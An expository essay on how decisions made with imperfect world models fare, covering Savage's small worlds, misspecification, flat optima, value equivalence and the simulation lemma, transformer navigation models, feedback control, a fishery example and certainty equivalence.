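# How imperfect world models guide decisions, and when model errors become catastrophic

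## World models, decisions and what it means for a model to be wrong

A world model is an agent's representation of how its situation will develop, including in response to the agent's own actions. The agent may be a person, a firm, a regulator or a machine. Decision theory, economics, control theory and the theory of learning agents all study choices made with such models, and in all four fields the models are simpler than the world and wrong in places. Most of these errors do little harm, but a few ruin the agent, and the measured size of an error is a poor predictor of the harm it will do.

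A driver whose outdated road map shows a street that the city has since closed reaches the barrier, turns round and loses ten minutes. If the map instead shows a bridge that a flood carried away last month, a driver who approaches it fast at night could be killed. The map contains the same mistake in both cases, a road that can no longer be used, but the driver approaching the missing bridge may discover it too late to stop.

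### The terms of a decision

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, gave decision theory much of its vocabulary. A state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An action (Savage wrote "act") attaches a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash. The cook can also throw the egg away.

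A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent may meet, such as "use the saucer, and tip the egg in only if it smells fresh". Savage treated the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an omelet is worth one point per egg and a dirty saucer subtracts half a point. If the cook thinks the egg has a 5 percent chance of being rotten, breaking it into the bowl has an expected value of 5.7, breaking it into the saucer 5.45, and throwing it away 5, so the cook chooses the bowl. Regret is the value lost compared with a stated benchmark, here the best action given the true odds. If the true chance is 20 percent, the bowl is worth 4.8 and the saucer 5.3, so the cook's regret is half a point. If the true chance were 8 percent, the bowl would still be the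 best choice, and the cook's wrong estimate would cause no regret.

Many decisions bring rewards over time. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The weights on all present and future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

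Relative entropy, or KL divergence, measures how easily an observer can tell that data came from one probability distribution rather than another. For a true distribution p and a model q, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all outcomes. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and the model assumes it is fair, the divergence is 0.020 per toss, and an observer who initially considers the two possibilities equally likely needs about 150 tosses to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the fair coin. If the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.37 per toss and about eight tosses are enough.

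This measure does not depend on the stakes. Suppose the bridge is out one night in a thousand, but the driver's model puts the rate at one night in a hundred thousand. The relative entropy is then 0.0036 per crossing, so it takes about 830 crossings to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the driver's model. More likely than not, the bridge will be out on at least one of those crossings. Each safe crossing very slightly favors the wrong model, so all the evidence against it comes from crossings when the bridge is out.

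### Savage's small worlds

Savage's theory holds that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will choose as if maximizing expected value, under some set of personal probabilities and some scale of values. Taken literally, the theory requires a person to make one decision in a lifetime, by surveying every possible state of the world and every possible policy and picking the best. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People instead use what Savage called a small world, a description simple enough that they can think through their options before choosing.

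A small world neglects distinctions between states. "The brown egg is rotten" completely describes a world with one egg, but in a world with a dozen it covers 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and bad among the other eleven. A small world also neglects distinctions between consequences. In Savage's example, Jones has a thousand dollars and may buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep the money. In the small world, each choice has a certain outcome. But the value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets a long vacation somewhere warm, and the value of the cash depends on inflation and on whether somebody in the family falls ill. A consequence in the small world is therefore a gamble in the larger one, which Savage called the grand world.

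When is such a simplification harmless? Savage found that a small world can satisfy every axiom and still yield the wrong probabilities. Let g and h be two prizes, h the better one, and let B be some event. The probability that the person's small-world choices reveal for B is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the person's grand-world probability and E(h − g) is the expected amount by which h is worth more than g. The two probabilities agree only if the advantage of h over g is, on average, the same whether or not B happens. Suppose Jones thinks a dry summer exactly as likely as a wet one, and a convertible is worth three points to him in a dry summer and one in a wet one. Offered bets on the weather with the convertible as the prize, he will choose as if the chance of a dry summer were 75 percent. His choices are perfectly consistent. The trouble begins when somebody takes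 the 75 percent out of that small world and uses it to decide about something else, such as irrigation.

Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way. The number drawn from a lottery drum, for example, plainly has no bearing on what a car is worth. But Savage could find no general test that a person could apply without already knowing the grand world in detail, and called this "ground for caution". Savage also admitted, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds".

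Later writers have emphasized this difficulty more than Savage did. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that the axioms require a person's bets to be consistent with one another but not accurate. On Binmore's reading, Savage expected people to work through the implications of every piece of news they might receive, revise their snap judgments until these fitted together, and only then apply the theory. That is feasible in a small world. Binmore compares economists who apply the theory everywhere to people who use flat geometry on a round earth, where the angles of a small triangle add up to very nearly 180 degrees but those of a large one do not. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues instead that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the problem at hand with that of a gambler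 in a pure game of chance. Whether the analogy is good or bad, no calculation inside the small world can show that the simplification was harmless.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

*Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty, which *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) defines briefly. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when the agent has a single, fully specified probability model. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several probability models is right, assuming that one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that none of them is right.

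Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference between risk and ambiguity in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on red involves only risk, since the chance of winning is one in three. A bet on black is ambiguous, because the chance could be anything from zero to two in three. Many people prefer a bet on red to one on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single set of odds fits both preferences, because the first requires black's chance to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third. These people are avoiding bets with unknown odds, which Formenti argues is defensible when the stakes are high.

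Ellsberg's bettor still knows a good deal, because the 60 black and yellow balls can be split in only 61 ways. But if the person who draws the ball can see the colors and dislikes paying out, no split describes the game. A bettor who has considered all 61 has still left out the true model.

Adding more models to the set might turn misspecification back into ambiguity, and *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) acknowledges that the distinction may look artificial. It uses "ambiguity" only for cases in which the models form a restricted family, often one with a few adjustable parameters. Hansen and Marinacci warn that enlarging the family has a drawback, because an agent that allows for too many ways of being wrong may have little of value to say about the decision. Formenti bases the distinction on the agent's attitude to its own set of models.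 Under ambiguity, the agent expects that enough further evidence would settle its beliefs on some member of the set, whereas under misspecification it makes no such commitment. This distinction is probably more useful because it does not depend on the size of the set.

Of the three, misspecification is the normal condition. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) develops a decision criterion for it, starting from remarks by two statisticians. George Box wrote in 1976 that since all models are wrong, a scientist must be "alert to what is importantly wrong", and should not worry about mice when there are tigers about. David Cox replied in effect, in 1995, that merely calling all models wrong does not help, because the word "model" already implies simplification and the idea that a few formulas could describe a complex physical, biological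 or social system exactly is "patently absurd". He wanted a model to capture the important stable aspects of the system. Together, the two remarks imply that a modeller should ask which of a model's errors matter for the decision at hand, rather than whether the model is true.

### Why the truth is usually not on the list

Realizability is the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A model, or a set of models, is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true process. Suppose an agent assumes that coin tosses are independent with some unknown bias, but the coin actually follows a simple rule, alternating strictly between heads and tails. The agent will settle on a one-half chance of heads and never learn to predict the next toss.

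Formal work on decisions has often assumed realizability, following the statistician Abraham Wald, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the assumption "often questionable". It is hard to satisfy for an agent that is part of the world it models, partly because the agent is smaller than the world. An agent with n bits of memory can distinguish at most 2^n situations, but the world contains those n bits and everything else, so the agent must group many different states together. Grouping does no harm in itself if the states in each group behave alike for the agent's purposes, as different arrangements of air molecules do for a cook. But the states may not behave alike, and the correct odds for the groups may be too complex for the agent to compute.

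Realizability is even harder to achieve when the agent is part of the world it models, because a complete model would have to include the agent and therefore the model itself. Two drivers approaching the same junction cannot each have a complete model of the other, since each model would have to contain a full copy of the driver who holds it, plus the rest of the other driver. Realizability can hold in closed settings with known rules, such as a card game or a simulation whose designer specified every transition. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition. Outside such settings, an agent has no general way to ensure realizability.

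### Errors of parameter, structure, measurement and omission

Suppose a dispatcher who sends trucks across a river plans with a model in which each crossing takes twelve minutes. If the true average is fifteen, the model has a parameter error, meaning that its form is right but one of its numbers is wrong. The dispatcher can correct the number using a week of crossing records.

If the crossing time rises steeply with the number of trucks on the bridge but the model treats it as a constant, the error is structural, because no single value is right for both light and heavy traffic. The model can fit records from quiet days, so it will look accurate until the dispatcher sends forty trucks at once.

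Measurement errors enter between the world and the model. Suppose the dispatcher closes the bridge when the river passes a certain height, and the gauge on the pier reads half a meter low. The dispatcher will leave the bridge open when the river is up to half a meter too high, even though the rule is sound. More readings from the same gauge will not reveal the fault, though a second gauge might.

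Omission means that the model leaves out something that matters. For example, the bridge has a weight limit, but the plan doesn't include weight. Savage addressed one version of this problem by adding states to the model. A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg will spoil an omelet can use four states instead of two, pairing each condition of the egg with each answer to that question. This works for any doubt the cook can put into words. Economists call the remaining cases unawareness, which *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) treats as a separate branch of the literature alongside risk and ambiguity.

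In *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, Modica (1991) built an agent's suspicion that its model is incomplete into the theory of choice. Savage's agent neglects distinctions that it could have drawn, whereas Modica's agent is unaware of the distinctions its model omits but suspects that some exist. It may therefore value a sure prize differently from an action that only appears to guarantee the same prize. The smaller that difference, the more the agent trusts its model.

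Suspicion of this kind can make an agent careful, but it doesn't reveal what the model leaves out. The model gives an omitted outcome probability zero, and Bayesian updating, which reweights hypotheses by how well they predicted the data, never raises a zero. The relative entropy from the truth to the model is infinite, and seeing one truck go through the deck is enough to refute the model. The dispatcher may have no sign of the omission before then.

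The four labels overlap, and one could equally describe the congestion on the bridge as an omitted variable. They are useful because they point to different repairs: more data, a different equation, another instrument, or someone who thinks to ask about weight.

### Severity and irreversibility

A catastrophe is a loss so large that no later action can restore most of the value attainable before it. Such a loss is both severe and irreversible, but losses often have only one of these properties. Severity is the amount of value lost. A loss is irreversible if the agent cannot recover some earlier options without an unacceptable sacrifice. A bakery whose oven fails in December may lose a tenth of the year's sales, but it can buy another oven and carry on. A family that sells a grandmother's piano will never get it back, but may live perfectly well without it. The driver at the missing bridge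 suffers a loss that is both severe and irreversible. Theories of learning have a related notion, the trap, which is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which its attainable value is permanently low.

We can quantify the difference by discounting future rewards. An agent that earns one unit of reward per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, has a total discounted reward of 100 units. If a breakdown stops all rewards for the next ten steps and the agent then recovers fully, it loses 9.6 units. If every later reward is permanently cut by 1 percent, it loses only one unit, and if rewards stop permanently, it loses all 100.

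With γ = 0.9, the total discounted value of the future is only 10 units, and the same ten-step breakdown removes 6.5 of them. The loss is as reversible as before, but most of the recovery now falls beyond the effective horizon. A firm with a large loan due next week is in a similar position, because customers who return next month will be too late to help it repay the loan.

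## Why a wrong model can still lead to nearly the best decision

Most errors in a world model do far less harm than wrongly expecting a bridge to exist or a loan to be repaid, for two main reasons. The value of an action usually changes slowly near the best one, so an action that is slightly off is almost as good. Many errors also concern things that don't affect the choice.

### Flat optima

Let V(a) be the value of choosing a quantity a, such as a price or an order size, and let a* be the best choice. If V is smooth, a Taylor expansion around a* gives

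V(a) ≈ V(a*) + V′(a*)(a − a*) + ½V″(a*)(a − a*)².

At a smooth peak the slope V′(a*) is zero, so the middle term vanishes and the loss is about ½|V″(a*)|(a − a*)². Halving the error in the action cuts the loss to a quarter. A small error in the model usually shifts the chosen action in proportion, so the loss is also quadratic in the model error. The same holds for many control systems designed from slightly wrong models.

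The economic order quantity, a formula for how much stock to order at a time, can keep costs close to the minimum even when its inputs are wrong. Suppose a shop sells D kettles a year, pays K for each delivery and pays h to store one kettle for a year. If it orders Q kettles at a time, it needs D/Q deliveries and holds Q/2 kettles on average, so its yearly cost is KD/Q + hQ/2. The order size with the lowest yearly cost is Q* = √(2KD/h), where delivery and storage each make up half the total. Ordering Q instead multiplies the storage cost by Q/Q* and the delivery cost by Q*/Q, so the total is ½(Q/Q* + Q*/Q) times the minimum.

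With sales of 1,200 kettles a year, a charge of $50 per delivery and storage at $3 per kettle per year, the shop should order 200 kettles at a time, which costs $600 a year. If it orders 300, which is 50 percent too many, it pays $650, or 8.3 percent more. If its model puts demand at twice the true figure, the shop orders 283 at a time, only about 41 percent too many, because the best order size grows with the square root of demand. It then pays $636, about 6 percent above the minimum.

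The same model forecasts a yearly cost of $849, a third more than the shop will actually pay. Although that forecast is poor, using the model to decide how much to order works nearly as well as knowing the true demand. A tenfold overestimate of demand, however, raises the cost by 74 percent.

The argument holds only if value has a smooth peak inside the permitted range. If value has a kink at the optimum, the loss grows in proportion to the error instead of staying negligible for small errors. For example, if a caterer must refund $30 for each missing meal at a wedding, being five meals short costs $150 and being ten short costs $300. The best permitted choice may also lie at a limit, where value is still rising. The best load for a truck on a bridge with a 20-tonne limit is 20 tonnes. A dispatcher who thinks the limit is 19 tonnes gives up a twentieth of the freight, but one who thinks it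 is 21 may lose the truck. Payoffs can also be discontinuous. If a ferry leaves at noon, arriving a minute late may be as bad as arriving an hour late.

Linear problems, such as deciding how much to ship along each of many routes, are an intermediate case. The best plan usually sits at a corner of the set of feasible plans, so a small error in the predicted costs can switch the choice to a distant corner, as *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (Tan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out. But a large change of plan need not cause a large loss. If the inland road takes 60 minutes and the coast road takes 61, a driver who expects the coast road to take 59 drives an entirely different route and arrives one minute later. The loss is at most the error in each predicted unit cost times the difference in that quantity between the chosen plan and the best one, added up over all the quantities.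 This limit shrinks in proportion to the prediction error, rather than with its square, and the loss can be serious when the quantities are large.

### Errors that do not bear on the choice

A driver can still use a street map that shows every house in the wrong color, even though the map is useless to a painter. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has a precise version of this idea.

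An agent can evaluate a policy by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update. It starts with a provisional value v for every state, then replaces the value of each state s by

E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)],

the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted average value of the state that follows. Here A is the action the policy selects and S′ is the next state. With enough repetitions, the values converge to the true values of the policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if all these updates come out the same in both.

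Suppose a delivery van's next stop is worth 0, 5 or 10 points, with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. A model that always predicts the 5-point stop is wrong half the time, but it gives the same update as the true probabilities because the average is 5 points in both cases. If the best stop becomes worth 20 points, the true average rises to 7.5, but the simple model still predicts 5.

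Whether a model is value equivalent therefore depends on what it is used for. Grimm and colleagues show that the set of adequate models shrinks as the number of policies and functions grows, until only the true model is left. Before then, the set can be very large. In a world with 100 states and four actions, 39,600 independent numbers describe the transitions. Requiring correct updates for all policies and ten independent value functions can leave as many as 36,000 of them undetermined. Like the odds that Savage's Jones put on a dry summer, a model that suits the agent's current goals may fail when those goals change.

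Engineers usually fit models by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimizing the relative entropy from the truth to the model. This measure doesn't account for how much each error affects the decision, so when a model is too simple to get everything right, fitting may use the model's limited capacity on details that don't matter. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They also compared maximum likelihood with fitting for value equivalence in small simulated tasks, including moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. In each task they fitted models to data from random actions, planned with them and tried the resulting policies in the task itself. Models fitted for value equivalence generally led to better policies, and in the first two tasks the advantage was especially large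 when the models had little capacity.

Decision-focused learning applies the same principle to forecasting. The usual procedure fits a forecast to past data and then chooses the best plan for that forecast. A decision-focused method instead adjusts the forecast to improve the actual results of the plans based on it.

Tan and colleagues compared four methods on synthetic shipping problems with up to 300 routes. Each route's cost depended on 60 observed features, in most tests through a fourth-degree polynomial, but every method could fit only a straight-line relationship. Their own method added a penalty that made the plan change smoothly with the forecast, and it used the penalized plan both in training and when making decisions. With 100 routes and between 80 and 140 training examples, it produced the cheapest plans, although two other decision-focused methods predicted the costs more accurately.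 When the true relationship was a straight line, the three decision-focused methods made about equally good decisions. As the misspecification got worse, their method's advantage grew, and ordinary least squares deteriorated most.

Some of the extra prediction error may be harmless. One version of the training criterion is minimized by forecasting twice the average cost, and doubling every cost does not change which plan is cheapest. Decision-focused training is not always better, however. Tan and colleagues cite theoretical comparisons in which the ordinary procedure does at least as well when the family of forecasts contains the truth and data are plentiful. The ordinary procedure is weaker under misspecification, when no forecast in the family is exactly right and the forecaster has to choose which errors to accept.

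### How one-step errors add up

A forecaster often knows only that a model is roughly accurate one step ahead. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved that this is enough to bound the error over a whole sequence of decisions. Their simulation lemma applies to Markov decision processes, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. They used it to calculate how often an agent must visit a state before its estimates there are good enough for planning.

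In its modern form, the lemma assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward of any state. For each state and policy, add up the absolute errors in the probabilities of all possible next states, and let ε_T be the largest such total. Then for any policy, the value computed in the model differs from the true value by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

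The first term is a reward error repeated at every step of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The second term contains the horizon twice. At each step, up to ε_T/2 of the probability goes to the wrong states. Landing in a wrong state can distort the value of the entire future, which is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). This error can recur at every step, which gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that this reasoning counts some probability more than once. Imagine following the model and the world side by side. Once part of the probability has gone to the wrong states, it cannot go astray for the first time again. The two distributions still share at least a fraction (1 − ε_T/2)^t of their probability after t steps, and adding up the discounted differences gives a bound of

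1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

Suppose the rewards are exactly right and the model misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step, so ε_T = 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the greatest possible value is 10 and the error is at most 0.83. With γ = 0.99, the greatest possible value is 100 and the error can reach 49.7, while the older bound gives 99. If the model misplaces 2 percent at γ = 0.99, the new bound is 66.4, while the older bound is 198, which is useless because no policy is worth more than 100.

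No better bound exists under these assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. In the true world, an agent stays forever in a state that gives one unit of reward per step. In the model, it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. The bound treats the model and the world alike, so the example still reaches it if the two are swapped. The world then contains a trap that the model omits, which is the most damaging form a one-step error of a given size can take.

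Choosing a policy with the model can lose up to twice the error bound. The model may undervalue the best policy by the full bound and overvalue another by the same amount, so it ranks the worse policy higher and the agent chooses it. The lemma limits the size of this mistake but does not rule it out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a planning horizon within which such reversals stay small.

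### Good predictions from an unusable model

The simulation lemma requires the model to be accurate in every state and for every action. A model can score well on past data without meeting this requirement, because the data may contain few examples of the situations that a new decision would create.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used taxi rides in Manhattan to illustrate the problem. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict a taxi's next turn from its origin, its destination and the turns so far. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data contained only sequences of directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

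All three models did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly all of their predicted turns were legal, and the first model found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of origin and destination. But legal moves can be easy to find. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

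They therefore tested whether a model accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. The model trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. Next, they replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour, and counted how many routes remained valid.

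| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, varied street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The training routes in the first row averaged about 40 turns, so replacing 1 percent of turns would affect roughly a third of routes that long. Almost a third of the routes failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make a route fail in most cases. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so this model had no examples of recovering from one. The random walks included many, but when Vafa and colleagues replaced three quarters of the turns with the legal move that the random-walk model ranked least likely, only 51 percent of its routes were valid.

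Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed street maps from the models' routes. The maps contained impossible streets, and they concluded that none of the models had recovered the true map. Later work suggests that the random-walk model did have a good map but sometimes represented its position on it incorrectly, especially late in a long ride that was still far from its destination. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026, *World Modeling in Transformers*) could reliably identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from the network's internal activity, and could recover the correct next intersection for 89 percent of the legal moves they tested. When they artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, success in their version of the detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent.

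This correction does not help the models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 percent of the intersections in the first of these models, and it failed every ride in their detour test. So an agent that leaves its usual route can fail because its map is poor or because it misjudges where it is on a good map, and its ordinary predictions may not reveal either fault.

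In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point, to see what law it would extrapolate, and it produced a nonsensical one instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the difference between Kepler, who fitted curves to the orbits, and Newton, who explained them. Kepler's curves are enough for pointing a telescope, but planning to push an asteroid off its course requires knowing about the forces.

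### What a competent agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which. They assume that the agent's decision affects its reward but not the other variables, that no single decision is best under all circumstances, and that the agent knows what has changed. If the agent always chooses optimally, then in almost all environments of this kind its choices are enough to work out the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences the reward. If it has a small regret, meaning its expected reward falls slightly short of the optimum, its choices are enough to work out an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

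Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the idea to agents whose actions change the world. Consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as n successive steps, and suppose that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then an observer who sees only the agent's policy can estimate the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

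√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. In both, it tries an action many times, aiming to get a certain result either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which its choice switches shows roughly how often it expects the result. An agent that is competent only at one-step goals need not reveal the transition probabilities through its choices, because it can achieve those goals without knowing them.

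The model that such an agent must contain is more accurate, relative to the true probability, for common events than for rare ones. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event that happens half the time. For an event that happens one time in a thousand, like the missing bridge, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence while treating the event as impossible. The theorem also assumes a fixed, finite environment that is fully visible to the agent and in which the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps it can't escape.

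## How feedback and replanning absorb model errors

An agent that sees the results of its actions can often compensate for its model's errors, even if it never corrects the model. A driver whose map places a turning 50 meters too early will still turn when the street appears. In closed-loop planning, the agent revises its actions as observations arrive instead of fixing them all in advance, as in open-loop planning, so an early error need not persist to the end.

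### Plan, act, observe, replan

Receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control, is a standard way to combine a model with feedback. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Use the model to find the best sequence of actions over the next several steps.
3. Carry out only the first of these actions.
4. Observe the result, and plan again from there.

The agent uses the later actions in each plan only to judge whether the first one leads somewhere good, then usually discards them. The planning horizon moves forward with every step, which gives the method its name.

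Suppose a ferry crosses a river in ten legs of 100 meters, and its autopilot uses a model that omits a current that pushes the ferry 3 meters downstream on each leg. If the autopilot sets the whole course at the start, the ferry lands 30 meters downstream of the dock. If, with the same model, it measures its position after each leg and aims at the dock again, it corrects the drift from the first nine legs and lands only 3 meters away.

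Replanning takes time and computing power, so it may be useful to do it less often. In *AdaReP*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) analyzed what a robot loses by following an old plan. The loss depends on how far the robot may stray before it replans, how much model error has built up since the last plan, and how quickly small differences in the robot's state grow. Their method adjusts the permitted deviation as the robot moves. In 50 trials on a physical robot, the method used the planner over 80 percent less often and performed about as well.

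### A fishery with the wrong growth rate

Feedback can make the difference between a small loss and a ruinous one. Suppose a fish stock x, in thousands of tonnes, grows at a yearly rate of

r·x(1 − x/K),

where K = 100 is the largest stock the water can support and r = 0.4 is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is fastest when the stock is 50, where it adds 10 a year. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the most the fleet can take every year indefinitely. The manager believes that r is 0.5 and therefore puts the maximum at 12.5.

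If the manager sets a fixed quota of 12.5, a stock of 50 at first shrinks by 2.5 a year. As the stock shrinks, its natural growth slows, so the gap between catch and growth widens. The stock runs out after about 11 years (10 × arctan 2).

Now suppose the manager lets the fleet take a fixed share of whatever stock is present. The best share is r/2, which is 20 percent, but the manager sets it at 25 percent. The stock settles where growth equals catch:

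0.4(1 − x/100) = 0.25, so x = 37.5.

The fleet then catches 9.4 a year, about 6 percent less than the maximum. The manager still believes that r is 0.5, but the catch now falls whenever the stock does.

More generally, suppose the manager's estimate is r(1 + e). The fleet takes a share r(1 + e)/2, the stock settles at K(1 − e)/2, and the yearly catch is

(rK/4)(1 − e²).

The fraction lost is e², as at the flat optima of the previous section. This formula holds only up to e = 1, where the fleet removes fish at the rate r, as fast as even the smallest stock can grow, and the stock dwindles to nothing. The table gives the long-run yearly catch under each rule, starting from a stock of 50.

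| Manager's estimate of r | Fixed quota | Fixed share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0, after 11 years | 9.4 |
| 0.6 | 0, after 7 years | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 0, after 4 years | 0, after a long decline |

Even the correct quota is risky. If one bad season cuts the stock from 50 to 45, growth falls slightly below 10, and a fleet that keeps taking 10 a year will wipe out the stock in another 45 years. A fleet that takes 20 percent of the stock each year lets it recover.

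The fixed share works only if the manager knows roughly how many fish there are. If the survey overstates the stock by 60 percent, a catch set at 25 percent of the survey figure takes 40 percent of the real stock. The fleet is then removing fish at the rate r, and the stock collapses, falling from 50 to 25 after five years and to 10 after twenty.

The fishery could have survived either error alone. The wrong growth rate reduces the catch by 6 percent, and the biased survey would reduce it by 36 percent if the manager knew the true growth rate. Together they double the harvest rate, because the first error multiplies it by 1.25 and the second by 1.6.

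The decline is also easy to misread, because the survey figure falls from 80 to 50 over three years, and 50 is where the manager expects the stock to settle. It becomes clear that something is wrong only when the figure keeps falling. Overestimates of the stock contributed to the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992.

### Acting as if the estimate were exact

The fishery manager treats an estimate of r as the truth. This practice, certainty equivalence, takes its name from a narrower result of the 1950s. Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, traces the result to a US Navy-funded project at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Herbert Simon and three colleagues were trying to work out how much a Pittsburgh paint factory should produce each month, and how many people it should employ, without knowing future sales. They didn't have enough data or computing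 power to use a full probability distribution of sales for every type of paint.

They therefore approximated the factory's costs with a quadratic function. Simon proved in 1956 that with such a function, the planner can replace each uncertain future quantity with its expected value and still choose the right action for the first period. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) also treated decisions over several periods. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit Simon with the term and Theil with a similar result from 1954.

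The reason is easiest to see with a single decision. If the factory makes a units, demand turns out to be z, and the cost is (a − z)², then the expected cost is

(a − E z)² + Var(z).

The variance adds to the expected loss, but the choice of a doesn't affect it, so the best a depends only on the mean. This result depends on the quadratic loss penalizing errors equally in both directions. If each missing can of paint costs a factory three times as much as each surplus can, the factory should make enough to meet demand three times in four, and it can't find that quantity from the mean alone.

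According to Klein, the team calculated that its rules would have cut the factory's costs by 8.5 percent a year over six years. Even with cost estimates 100 percent too high or 50 percent too low, operations under these rules would have been only 11 percent more expensive than with correct estimates.

Hansen and Sargent (2004) point out in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that the planner in Simon and Theil's theorem knows the model and is uncertain only about the random shocks. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an engineer who estimates the model from data and then treats the estimate as exact.

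Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, bounded the loss from treating an estimated model as exact. In the systems they studied, the next state is Ax + Bu plus random noise, where x is the current state, u is the control, and A and B are matrices. The cost is quadratic in deviations and control effort. The engineer estimates A and B, each with an error of at most ε, and computes the control rule that would be best if the estimates were exact. If ε is small enough, the rule's average cost exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times ε². The estimation error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations, so a hundred times as much data reduces this bound by a factor of a hundred.

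A simple example in continuous time has the same small loss, and also a point at which control fails. Let x be a ship's distance from its course, and let the helm change x at a rate u. The total cost is x² + u² added up over time. In the engineer's model nothing else moves the ship, so the best rule is u = −x, and the total cost from a starting distance of 1 is 1. But a current actually pushes the ship away from the course at a rate cx. The total cost under the engineer's rule is then 1/(1 − c), compared with c + √(1 + c²) under the best rule for the true system.

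With c = 0.1, these costs are 1.111 and 1.105, a difference of about half a percent. With c = 0.5, the cost of the engineer's rule is 24 percent above the minimum, and with c = 0.9 it is almost four and a half times the minimum. At c = 1, the current exactly cancels the helm, and the ship never returns to its course.

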